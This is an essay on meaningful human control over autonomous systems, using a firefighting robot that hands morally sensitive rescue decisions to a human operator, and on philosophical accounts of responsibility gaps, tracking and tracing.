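# Meaningful human control and the full handover of morally sensitive decisions

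## Autonomous systems, human oversight and handover

Meaningful human control is the principle that people, not machines, should stay in control of consequential decisions and so remain answerable for them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and researchers now also apply it to cars, medicine and rescue work. One way to follow the principle is to let a machine handle routine matters alone but, when a situation is morally sensitive, pass the whole decision to a person before it is due.

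In firefighting, a robot searching a burning office building may find a critically injured victim, and someone must then decide whether to send firefighters in. The building will stand for only a limited time, and the temperature inside may already have passed the safety limit. Firefighters may die if they go in, but the victim may die if they don't. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) simulated this decision in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, drawing on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot. Real firefighting robots mostly run by remote control, as Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) reported in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. The question of who decides hardly comes up while a firefighter steers every movement, but it does once the robot is autonomous.

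An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Few machines are autonomous in everything they do. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) uses a common robotics definition that divides any task into sensing, planning and acting. A robot may be independent in one of these and not in another. The firefighting robot might find its own way through the smoke but have no part in decisions about the crew.

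That decision is morally sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues use the term for situations in which one's actions can directly or indirectly affect someone else's welfare, rights or values. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every decision at a fire, including which corridor to search next, since any delay may lead to a death. A robot that sorts decisions by moral sensitivity therefore has to treat it as a matter of degree. The simulated robot does this by predicting a score and comparing it with a threshold.

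Above the threshold, a handover transfers the decision or task from the machine to a person. In a full handover, the person makes the entire decision, though the machine may carry it out and may continue other work in the meantime. In a partial handover, the machine still takes part in making the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's place in an automated process in relation to a loop. The word may come from control theory, where a system continuously measures and adjusts its own state. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual positions and the weakness of each.

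A person in the loop influences every decision cycle. This suits uncertain surroundings in which the machine performs badly alone, but it slows the work down, and the person may lack the information or options to make a difference at each step. A person on the loop supervises and steps in when needed, as when one worker watches several assembly robots. This frees the supervisor's time but requires them to keep track of the machine and its surroundings and to trust it to the right degree. Supervisors rarely intervene if they trust the machine too much and intervene all the time if they trust it too little. With the person out of the loop, the machine completes the task by itself. Some driver-assistance systems work this way, overriding the driver when a collision is too close for a human to react. However, people who no longer do a task lose the skill and awareness they would need if the machine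 failed. Even then, they can stay in command in a wider sense by setting the conditions under which the system runs and the penalties when it goes wrong.

Occupying one of these positions does not by itself give a person control. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, argues that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. According to Methnani and colleagues, a person may lack enough information to influence the process rationally, or may lack influence over the parts of the system that matter.

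Both were missing in their civilian example, the Apple Card. Customers complained that the card's algorithm gave men far higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Apple had plenty of staff to take the complaints, but Goldman Sachs had supplied the system, and Apple's representatives did not know how it worked. They could tell callers only that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but faulted the lack of transparency and the handling of appeals.

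More reliable machines will not necessarily make human oversight more effective. Reinmund and colleagues cite human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information in mind and be able to take over when needed. A firefighter who has watched a robot make good decisions for an hour is poorly placed to notice a decision that should have been left to a person. Philosophers have therefore asked for more than a human's presence. They want the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons (tracking) and its behaviour to be traceable to a person who understands it and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

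### Variable autonomy and its five questions

The loop vocabulary also implies that the person's role is fixed. In variable autonomy, the division of control between person and machine can change during use, anywhere from full autonomy to complete remote control. The idea dates from the 1970s and has many names, including adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and traded control. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers and found that some authors give different terms the same meaning and others offer no definition.

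Most early uses of variable autonomy had nothing to do with ethics. For example, a rescue robot that loses its radio link may have to act more independently until the link returns. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, wanted to relieve tired operators who had to steer a robot through rubble while briefing their team-mates. Methnani and colleagues proposed variable autonomy as a route to meaningful human control, arguing that anyone who builds such a system must first write down who does what, and under which conditions. They sort designs by five questions: which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when. Verhagen and colleagues answer all five for firefighting, and their answers describe a pre-emptive full handover.

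A designer can adjust the machine's permissions (the actions it may take by itself), its obligations (how many tasks it has) or its capabilities (its access to information and to other machines). In the firefighting case, full handover withdraws only the robot's permission to decide whether the crew goes in. The robot can still map rooms, measure heat and put out small fires. Full handover therefore need not turn the robot back into a remote-controlled vehicle, and it does not fit the older scales of autonomy, on which human control falls as machine autonomy rises. Critics of those scales, whom Reinmund and colleagues summarise, hold that a system can have a great deal of both. A robot that runs most of a mission alone but has no authority over the gravest decisions would be an example.

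Only the operator can switch the level of autonomy in human-initiative designs, while in mixed-initiative designs the machine can do so too. The firefighting design is mixed: the robot passes on a decision when it classifies the situation as morally sensitive, and the operator can take a decision back when the robot has failed to recognise its sensitivity. This relies heavily on the robot's classification, because the operator may not notice a decision that the robot fails to pass on. If only the operator could switch, the design would not depend on that classification, but the operator would have to watch constantly. Mixed initiative can also lead to conflict between the operator and the software over who controls the robot, as Chiou and colleagues found when they moved from simulation to a physical robot. A firefighting design avoids the worst of this if the operator has the final say,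 and Verhagen and colleagues let the human change any allocation at any time.

Autonomy can vary continuously or in discrete steps. Full handover is a discrete step in which the decision passes from the robot to the person.

A corrective change responds to something that has already gone wrong. For example, the control software that Chiou and colleagues built monitors how well the robot is navigating and uses that measure to judge whether a switch is needed. A pre-emptive handover happens before the decision is due, to prevent a loss of control, and doesn't need an error to trigger it. In the burning building, the decision about the victim goes to a person because it is morally sensitive, even if the robot is working perfectly and its prediction about the victim's chances is correct.

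*When they change.* Designers can fix the division of control before a system goes into use or let it vary during operation. Here the handover happens during the mission, as the fire develops, but somebody had to decide in advance what counts as sensitive enough to trigger it. Methnani and colleagues warn that a transfer works only if the person who receives it is capable, available and authorised, and that in high-risk situations designers cannot assume an immediate takeover or even a reply. With a building about to collapse, an operator who hears of the victim early has minutes to weigh the choice, while a delay may already have ruled out some of the options. Designers also have to decide what the robot does if nobody answers, and any default, including waiting, will affect the victim.

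Verhagen and colleagues class their arrangement as on the loop because the operator supervises throughout. The label fits the routine part of the mission reasonably well, but it fits the decision about the crew poorly because the operator has no machine decision to supervise at that point.

### Approval, shared controls and correction

Pre-emptive full handover is easy to confuse with several arrangements that also put a person near the decision.

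Suppose the robot recommends sending the crew in and the operator accepts or rejects the recommendation. Formally, nothing happens without the operator's consent, but part of the decision has been handed over because the machine has already weighed the victim against the crew and reached an answer. That answer may sway the operator. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethics, cites laboratory work in which people who had worked with an industrial robot were more likely to favour the greater good over an inviolable moral rule. This evidence is limited because, as the study points out, most such experiments used brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options. It is still enough to distinguish approving a recommendation from making the decision.

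Full handover reduces this influence without removing it. The operator sees the victim only through the robot's cameras and sensors, and the robot's account of the situation determines what the operator will think about. Verhagen and colleagues therefore require that the robot's explanations raise moral awareness without biasing the choice. Whether any explanation can do both is an empirical question. For low-stakes choices, it may be enough for the operator to approve the robot's proposal. Verhagen's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, presents a firefighting system that proposes and explains intermediate destinations for the robot, where a poor proposal rarely causes more than a delay.

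In an early report on remotely operated vehicles, published in 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished sharing control, where person and machine act at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Chiou and colleagues prefer a stricter sense of sharing, in which the two inputs are blended and the robot follows a mixture of the joystick and its own steering. In a related form, the person drives while software prevents collisions. Blending makes sense for steering because there is usually a path between the two proposed. The decision about the crew has no such midpoint, and even if it did, it would be hard to say afterwards whose decision it had been.

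A supervisor can also step in after an error, and Methnani and colleagues cite evidence that robots perform better when a person can take over at the point of failure. A wrong turn in a corridor is easy to correct, and a bank can raise a credit limit that its algorithm set too low. But for decisions such as those involving a crew under a fallen roof, correction comes too late to count as control over the outcome. The firefighting design still includes correction as a backup for sensitive decisions that the robot wrongly treats as routine.

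### How the phrase arose and spread

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was less definite. It described an unmanned aircraft that reports a target to a supervisor, then said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the organisation Article 36, pointed out the difference between the two statements. A human always sets the terms of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" could cover almost anything. Article 36 instead asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which required at least adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack;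 and accountability for the outcome.

Article 36 describes the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" as a placeholder. "Appropriate" or "effective" would have left the same question open, and the phrase was meant to make states say what control consists of. Diplomats complained that it was vague, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think the vagueness helped. Non-specialists could understand the phrase, governments with different positions could all use it, and it moved discussion away from the intractable problem of defining an autonomous weapon. Many states used the phrase in the United Nations talks on such weapons, without agreeing on what it requires.

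As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether the control was supposed to be over a weapon system, certain of its functions, or each attack. Article 36 had insisted that a machine could not go from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement about each, though it did not ask for a person to approve every shot, since one attack may involve several targets. Pre-emptive full handover applies a similar idea to civilian work, with the individual morally sensitive decision in place of the individual attack.

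The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread beyond the military to autonomous systems in general. Researchers on automated driving apply it to inattentive drivers who must suddenly retake the wheel. In medicine, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) treated control as a design problem in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* and compared three ways of dividing moral decisions between people and software. Verhagen and colleagues' work on firefighting belongs to the same line of research. In war, holding fire is usually a way to avoid harm, but if a rescue team does nothing, the person it came to save may die.

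### Responsibility and accountability

Responsibility, as Methnani and colleagues use the term, is the forward-looking duty to act so that harm does not occur. It differs from accountability, the duty to explain and answer for what was done, although people use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech. Before the fire, a brigade is responsible for training its operators, testing whether the robot recognises sensitive situations, and making sure that someone with authority over the crew can be reached. After the fire, the person who sent the crew in, or kept it out, is accountable for that decision and must explain it.

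That account may go to different audiences. Methnani and colleagues borrow a list from the political scientist Mark Bovens that includes courts, professional bodies, elected representatives, auditors and the public, each of which calls people to account in its own way. They add that accountability is a means of control, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to make it carefully. This incentive affects only people who can be identified, and a record of the operator's keystrokes will not identify the designer who set the robot's threshold too high. Methnani and colleagues therefore describe a chain of responsibility that runs from researchers and developers to users and policymakers.

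Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and nobody involved can fairly be held responsible. The name is slightly misleading, since it refers to the lack of someone to answer for the harm afterwards.

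## Philosophical theory: when control makes someone responsible

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term to describe a problem with machines that learn. He started from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine, which is according to who has knowledge and control. An operating manual, written or implied, describes what the machine will do in normal use, and this gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

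A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the choice depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. Better engineering would not remove such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

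Matthias doubted that human supervision could close the gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Other machines work too fast, or handle too many variables, for anyone to follow. This is a strong objection to having a person check everything, but a weaker one to passing a few selected decisions to a person. A fire brigade may have an officer free to decide about one victim even if it has nobody to watch the robot constantly.

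Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) uses the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Respect for the enemy requires this, he argues, and grieving relatives are owed an explanation. He then imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial.

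The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns can also make choices they never predicted, and blaming them for those would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to hold responsible, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will stray. But the comparison with artillery weakens as the weapon makes more of the choices itself. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be punished unless it can suffer, and he doubts any machine will have that capacity. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

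The argument applies by degrees. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 still resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray, so their commanders could be held responsible for them. He also accepted that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a time, though he expected the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to remove people from those decisions. Even when a human makes the final decision, it may be unclear who is responsible, as when a fighter pilot fires because software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile. The same difficulty could arise after a full handover, since the operator still depends on the robot's sensors.

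### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that gaps can open in four forms of responsibility, and that most proposed remedies address only some of them.

A culpability gap arises when people act wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse. For example, the driver of an automated car relies on the manufacturer's system, which uses software from a second company and perhaps a learning component from a third, with data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. If the car crashes, the crash may have been avoidable even though no individual could have predicted or prevented it. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such cases long before machine learning, and political theorists call this the problem of many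 hands. Opaque software makes the problem worse because it makes intention, foresight and control harder to establish. Culpability gaps weaken the incentive to take care and make victims less likely to receive compensation, and the public may direct its anger at a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people can explain to one another why they acted as they did. A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, because those reasons are hidden inside a program, leaves a gap in moral accountability even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody deserves blame. Engineers can also create such a gap among themselves if they never discuss what their system is for.

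Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their decisions to a public forum. When a government bases decisions on artificial intelligence, discretion shifts towards technical experts and data analysts, many of them at private companies. The work of these experts and analysts is harder for the public to scrutinise.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and, ideally, to do some good. An engineer or manager who considers only the technical benefits leaves a gap in active responsibility even before anything has gone wrong. Naming the operator who must decide about the crew would not close that gap.

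Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the four gaps to criticise three common reactions. Fatalists, among whom they count Matthias and Sparrow, treat the problem as new and intractable, but they consider only culpability for learning machines. Deflationists dismiss it as a false problem and so overlook the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Solutionists expect a single technical or legal tool to solve the whole problem. But software that explains its output will not help much if a doctor has no time or incentive to pass the explanation on, and stricter liability rules may compensate victims without making anyone more careful or better informed.

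### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a broader remedy. They take the idea from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which builds its account on the philosophy of free will.

Compatibilists in that debate hold that people can be responsible for an action that has a full causal explanation, provided that they had the right kind of control. Some other philosophers believe that people are responsible only if their choices escape the ordinary influence of genes, brains and circumstances. The compatibilist view suits a theory of machines. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, delegating any decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists need not accept that conclusion, and can ask which kinds of delegation preserve control.

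Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". A person has it when the "mechanism" that leads to an action, meaning the process by which the person came to act, meets two conditions.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it must enable the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action, and to act on them, across a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help, and agree that helping would be right, but be unable to go outside. They have an excuse because the mechanism lets them recognise the reason but not act on it. Powerful drugs and direct manipulation of the brain excuse people on similar grounds. The test is how the actual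 mechanism would operate in different circumstances, whether or not the person could have changed the circumstances.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People take ownership of the way they decide when they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or resent them for it. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knowingly chose to rely on it. A victim of brainwashing does not meet this condition even though their behaviour responds to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

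### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with individual minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to the machines and organisations through which people act, so that the two conditions apply to a robot, its operators and its designers together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

They borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which excludes beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off and concludes that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, though Federer does go on to win. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. A belief tracks a fact only if it would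 have been different had the fact been different. For a robot that looks for victims, this gives two requirements:

- if there were a victim in the room, the robot would report one;
- if there were no victim in the room, the robot would not report one.

A good record is not enough to show that a system meets such requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on the snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

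Meaningful human control requires a system to track moral reasons as well as facts. The system must detect morally relevant changes in the facts, and if those changes alter the relevant people's reasons, its behaviour must change too. An imperfect system that works with probabilities can meet this standard, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else in the chain, not only to the operator, as long as the reasons are human and relevant. For example, an automated car should follow the traffic laws that a society has adopted, whatever its driver thinks of them.

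A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition extends this idea to cases with several people and machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

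This can require a great deal of understanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to enemy tampering and its operators' training. An official rule that makes the general responsible does not provide this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore see tracing as a way to put someone in place who is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as a way to find a culprit after one.

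A system can satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a firefighting robot might decide by itself whether to call the crew in. Over a wide range of fires, it responds to the heat, the state of the building and the victim's chances as the brigade thinks it should, and its decisions change to match the brigade's priorities. The programmers know in which unusual fires it would fail, but they assume that the officers will answer for its use. The officers accept that responsibility but believe the robot has no such limits. The robot satisfies tracking because it responds to the right reasons often enough, but it fails tracing because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division of knowledge between the programmers and commanders of a weapon, and they see a responsibility gap there even though nobody intends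 any misuse.

Suppose the robot learned to recognise living victims in drills where they all wore bright clothing. Like the classifier that looked at snow, it relies on the wrong feature and would miss a living victim in a dark coat. One officer understands the fault, knows people will hold her to account for it, and sends the robot in because she has no other. The robot meets the tracing condition because its behaviour can be traced back to her, but it fails the tracking condition because the brigade's reason for searching is to find living people, whatever they are wearing.

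The officer's case would be different if she wanted the robot to miss certain victims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the weapon meets both conditions because it responds to the reasons, however bad, of the person who deployed it. The attack is unlawful, but the commander is guilty of it, so there is no responsibility gap. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

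### Four design properties

Engineers cannot build a system directly from either condition. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two conditions into four properties of a system, using as examples an automated car and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews. The group, which included van den Hoven, arrived at the properties through structured discussion among engineers, designers and philosophers. The properties are design proposals, and the group did not test whether systems that have them produce fewer responsibility gaps.

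The system should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate, and it should stay within that domain. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask what it ought to do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. For the hiring program, the domain would have to account for the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves. Since people disagree about such values and cannot express them fully in numbers, the domain's boundary will remain imprecise. They conclude that people must decide when to depart from it.

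People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. An automated car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while its software assigns control to the driver. In hiring, employers, applicants and software need to work from the same definition of competence, but qualities such as creativity are hard to define.

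The third property matches responsibility to ability and authority. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A driver who can take the wheel at any time has full authority, but has too little ability to use it if the alarm sounds only at the last second. A manager who just signs off on the hiring program's recommendations has authority but takes no part in assessing the candidates. Putting all the blame on either of them makes that person a scapegoat.

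Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link requires anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system to know, when making it, that they are responsible for it. A backward link lets an investigator start from an outcome and find the human decisions that led to it, so people must log those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the backward link may require more than the original tracing condition, which requires a suitable person to exist but not that others can find out who it is.

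The brigade whose programmers and officers each had half of the necessary understanding would lack several of these properties. Its officers misunderstand the robot, and its programmers do not see themselves as morally responsible for their own decisions. A designer could discover both faults before a fire by questioning them.

### Which reasons count

The word "reasons" in the tracking condition is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An officer who wants to reach a victim and believes that the stairs will hold has a motivating reason to send the crew up. If the stairs are about to collapse, she has a strong normative reason to keep the crew out. A robot would call the crew in if it tracked her motives, but not if it tracked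 the normative reasons.

Researchers often write as if motives were what mattered. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) still describes tracking as a system's ability to adhere to human reasons and intentions. This is convenient for engineers, who can at least try to infer a driver's intention from their behaviour.

The theory of guidance control supports the other reading. People under hypnosis or with an irresistible addiction act on motives, but they cannot respond to the facts that count against the action, such as the damage a drug is doing to their lives. If the tracking condition is justified by Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it too must concern normative reasons.

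Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can be read either way. They require responsiveness to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and they accept that people may disagree about which norms determine relevance, which suggests the normative reading. However, they also hold that the commander's unlawful attack passes the tracking condition, which makes sense only if her bad motives count as reasons. On the normative reading, the weapon would fail tracking and the commander's guilt would depend entirely on tracing.

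The normative reading also has a drawback. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same basic moral reason, which is to bring about the greatest happiness. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral because it does not belong to any particular person. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, the operator, the programmer and the fire chief have exactly the same reasons to save the victim, so a robot's tracking of those reasons cannot show which of them is responsible for what it does. Anyone who relies on tracking to identify the responsible person must therefore reject classical utilitarianism and many related theories. A requirement for engineers should not depend on the old dispute over whether those theories are true.

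Defenders of tracking can insist that some moral reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they apply to a person because of who that person is. An officer, for example, may owe a special duty to her own crew. This reply is plausible, but it still excludes theories that many philosophers hold. Defenders can instead return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. They would then lose the support of the theory of guidance control, and the robot would follow the officer's mistake about the stairs.

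The third reply is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would establish only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. This reply seems the best of the three because it is compatible with every moral theory at issue and fits the original definition of tracking, which does not specify whose reasons the system must follow. However, it requires changes to some later work. Calvert describes a scale, devised by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that assigns "proximal" reasons to people close to the machine, such as a driver, and "distal" reasons to others, such as lawmakers. Designers could still use the scale to list the considerations that a system should respond to, but a place on it would no longer make anyone responsible.

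Even then, control would require tracking. The officer who sent in the robot that overlooked people in dark coats could be fully accountable for her decision, but the victims would be no safer.

### Control without a human decision each time

Neither condition requires a person to make every morally sensitive decision. Some writers on weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think Roorda is too confident that existing procedures will be enough, since commanders may not understand the weapons they deploy. But they agree that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time.

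A fire brigade could likewise decide in advance under what circumstances the robot may call the crew in, test whether the robot responds to them, and appoint an officer who understands the robot and accepts responsibility for its decisions. If the tests went well, the robot would meet both conditions without handing over a decision. A designer can also reduce the number of sensitive situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that cannot safely interact with cyclists but may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane.

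The four design properties do not require full handover either. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend shared control as a promising way to balance ability and authority in complex, fast-changing situations.

One reason to involve a person is that present machines are limited. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge that a robot able to start attacks unsupervised would fail the tracking condition somewhere as disorderly as a battlefield. A burning building may be just as hard for a machine to interpret. But this reason weakens as machines improve, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that highly autonomous weapons might one day be under meaningful human control.

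Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons who interact and communicate with one another can properly meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. A machine cannot recognise others as moral equals or respond to blame with justification or remorse. She takes this to support the claim that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong, however advanced they become.

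The claim does not follow from the two conditions alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to people and machines together, so the robot does not have to meet them by itself. A fire chief could agree with Battaglia that the robot bears no responsibility and still let it act under rules that the chief answers for. The conclusion that the robot must hand the decision over needs a further premise, that the person who answers for a morally sensitive decision should also make it.

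## The accountability argument for handing over the whole decision early

A fire chief can write good rules for a robot, test it thoroughly and accept responsibility for whatever it does. An argument that the robot should still pass the decision about the crew to a person, and do so early, must connect answering for a decision with making it. No single work sets out the whole argument, though several of its steps appear in the literature. In the list below, published work asserts the steps marked "stated". The argument also needs the steps marked "supplied", which its sources leave out.

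1. Someone must be able to answer for a morally sensitive decision. (Stated for killing in war; supplied for other decisions.)
2. A machine cannot answer for its decisions. (Stated.)
3. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they have enough knowledge, ability and authority. (Stated.)
4. The person who answers for a morally sensitive decision should also make it. (Supplied.)
5. Sharing the decision with a machine weakens the person's knowledge, ability and authority. (Supplied, with some support from work on causal responsibility.)
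6. If the harm is irreversible, correcting the decision afterwards may come too late. (Supplied; the sources state only that a person needs time to decide.)
7. Therefore, the machine should pass the whole decision to a person before it falls due. (Supplied, as the conclusion.)

Sparrow argued that someone must be answerable for deaths in war. It seems reasonable to extend this to rescue work, since the family of a victim nobody went in to save would also want to know why.

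Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, explains why a machine cannot be that person. Criminal liability requires a guilty intention, but a robot has only functional states that respond to inputs, like those of the human immune system, and no one can punish it. A company also has no mind of its own, but unlike a robot, it consists partly of people, whose actions make up the company's actions. Not everyone will accept this account of machine minds, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that no present-day robot can take blame or punishment in a way that would mean anything to the people it has harmed.

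Most of the conditions for holding a person to account come from *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), which requires autonomy, knowledge and capability. Commanders lack autonomy if somebody coerces them or shows them only the facts that favour a particular choice. A further condition, authority, comes from the design rule that a person's responsibility should match their authority and ability.

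The weakest premise is that whoever answers for a decision should also make it, because ministers already answer for their officials' decisions and commanders for their subordinates'. But a subordinate can explain the decision and take a share of the blame. If a lieutenant wrongly sends a crew into a building, both the lieutenant and the commander can answer for it. If a robot makes the same mistake, the commander can explain why the brigade trusted the robot, but nobody can say why it seemed right to risk these firefighters for this victim. The premise is therefore most convincing when the people affected deserve reasons for the particular decision, and less so when a good general policy is all they could reasonably ask for.

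### Making a decision and carrying it out

Some researchers define meaningful human control in a way that already requires a full handover. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines it as people making all moral decisions and machines making none. In the paper, a moral decision is any decision that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or safety, including a decision to do nothing or to delegate. The people who decide must have enough time, information and awareness of the situation. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, but it may not autonomously do anything that influences the outcome of the decision.

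This definition depends on a clear difference between making a decision and carrying it out, but three naval examples show that the difference is not always clear. A guided torpedo steers itself, but people made the moral decision before it left the ship, so few would say that the torpedo makes one when it hits its target. An intelligent naval mine explodes when it detects a ship whose sound matches a stored description. People have decided what kind of ship to attack, but they may not know which ship will pass or who will be on board. An unmanned surface vessel that acts against anything it classifies as a threat has even more freedom. No sensor measures "threat" directly, so the vessel has to interpret what the people who sent it would consider threatening.

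Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that these cases lie on a spectrum with no definite boundary. Experts have to judge whether a machine has any real freedom in interpreting its instructions. That makes the strict definition hard to enforce, because two experts could disagree about the mine even if both understand how it works.

The same problem affects the handover itself. If deciding to delegate counts as a moral decision, a robot that decides whether to refer a case to a person may already be making one. Suppose officers instruct it to refer every case in which it detects a living victim whom only the crew can reach. The robot then resembles the torpedo, because it applies a fairly precise instruction. If it instead estimates moral sensitivity from many features of a fire and compares the estimate with a threshold, it resembles the vessel, because it must interpret what its officers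 would consider sensitive. If it gets this wrong, the robot will make the decision about the victim.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a compromise in which the machine uses moral reasoning only to recognise that a situation is sensitive, and leaves the decision to a person. They call this a light form of moral agency. The design is sensible, but it breaks their own rule that machines make no moral decisions. If the machine starts the handover, the design can satisfy only a weaker rule, which lets the machine decide whether a case needs a person but not settle a case that does.

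### Whether advice makes a handover partial

Taken literally, the strict definition also forbids most advice, since a recommendation influences the outcome. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues allow a machine to take part in a moral task as long as it works closely with a person. Their example is a military system that compares courses of action, predicts risks and estimates harm to civilians. Explanations help the person trust it neither too much nor too little. Such a system probably could not be useful without influencing the decision.

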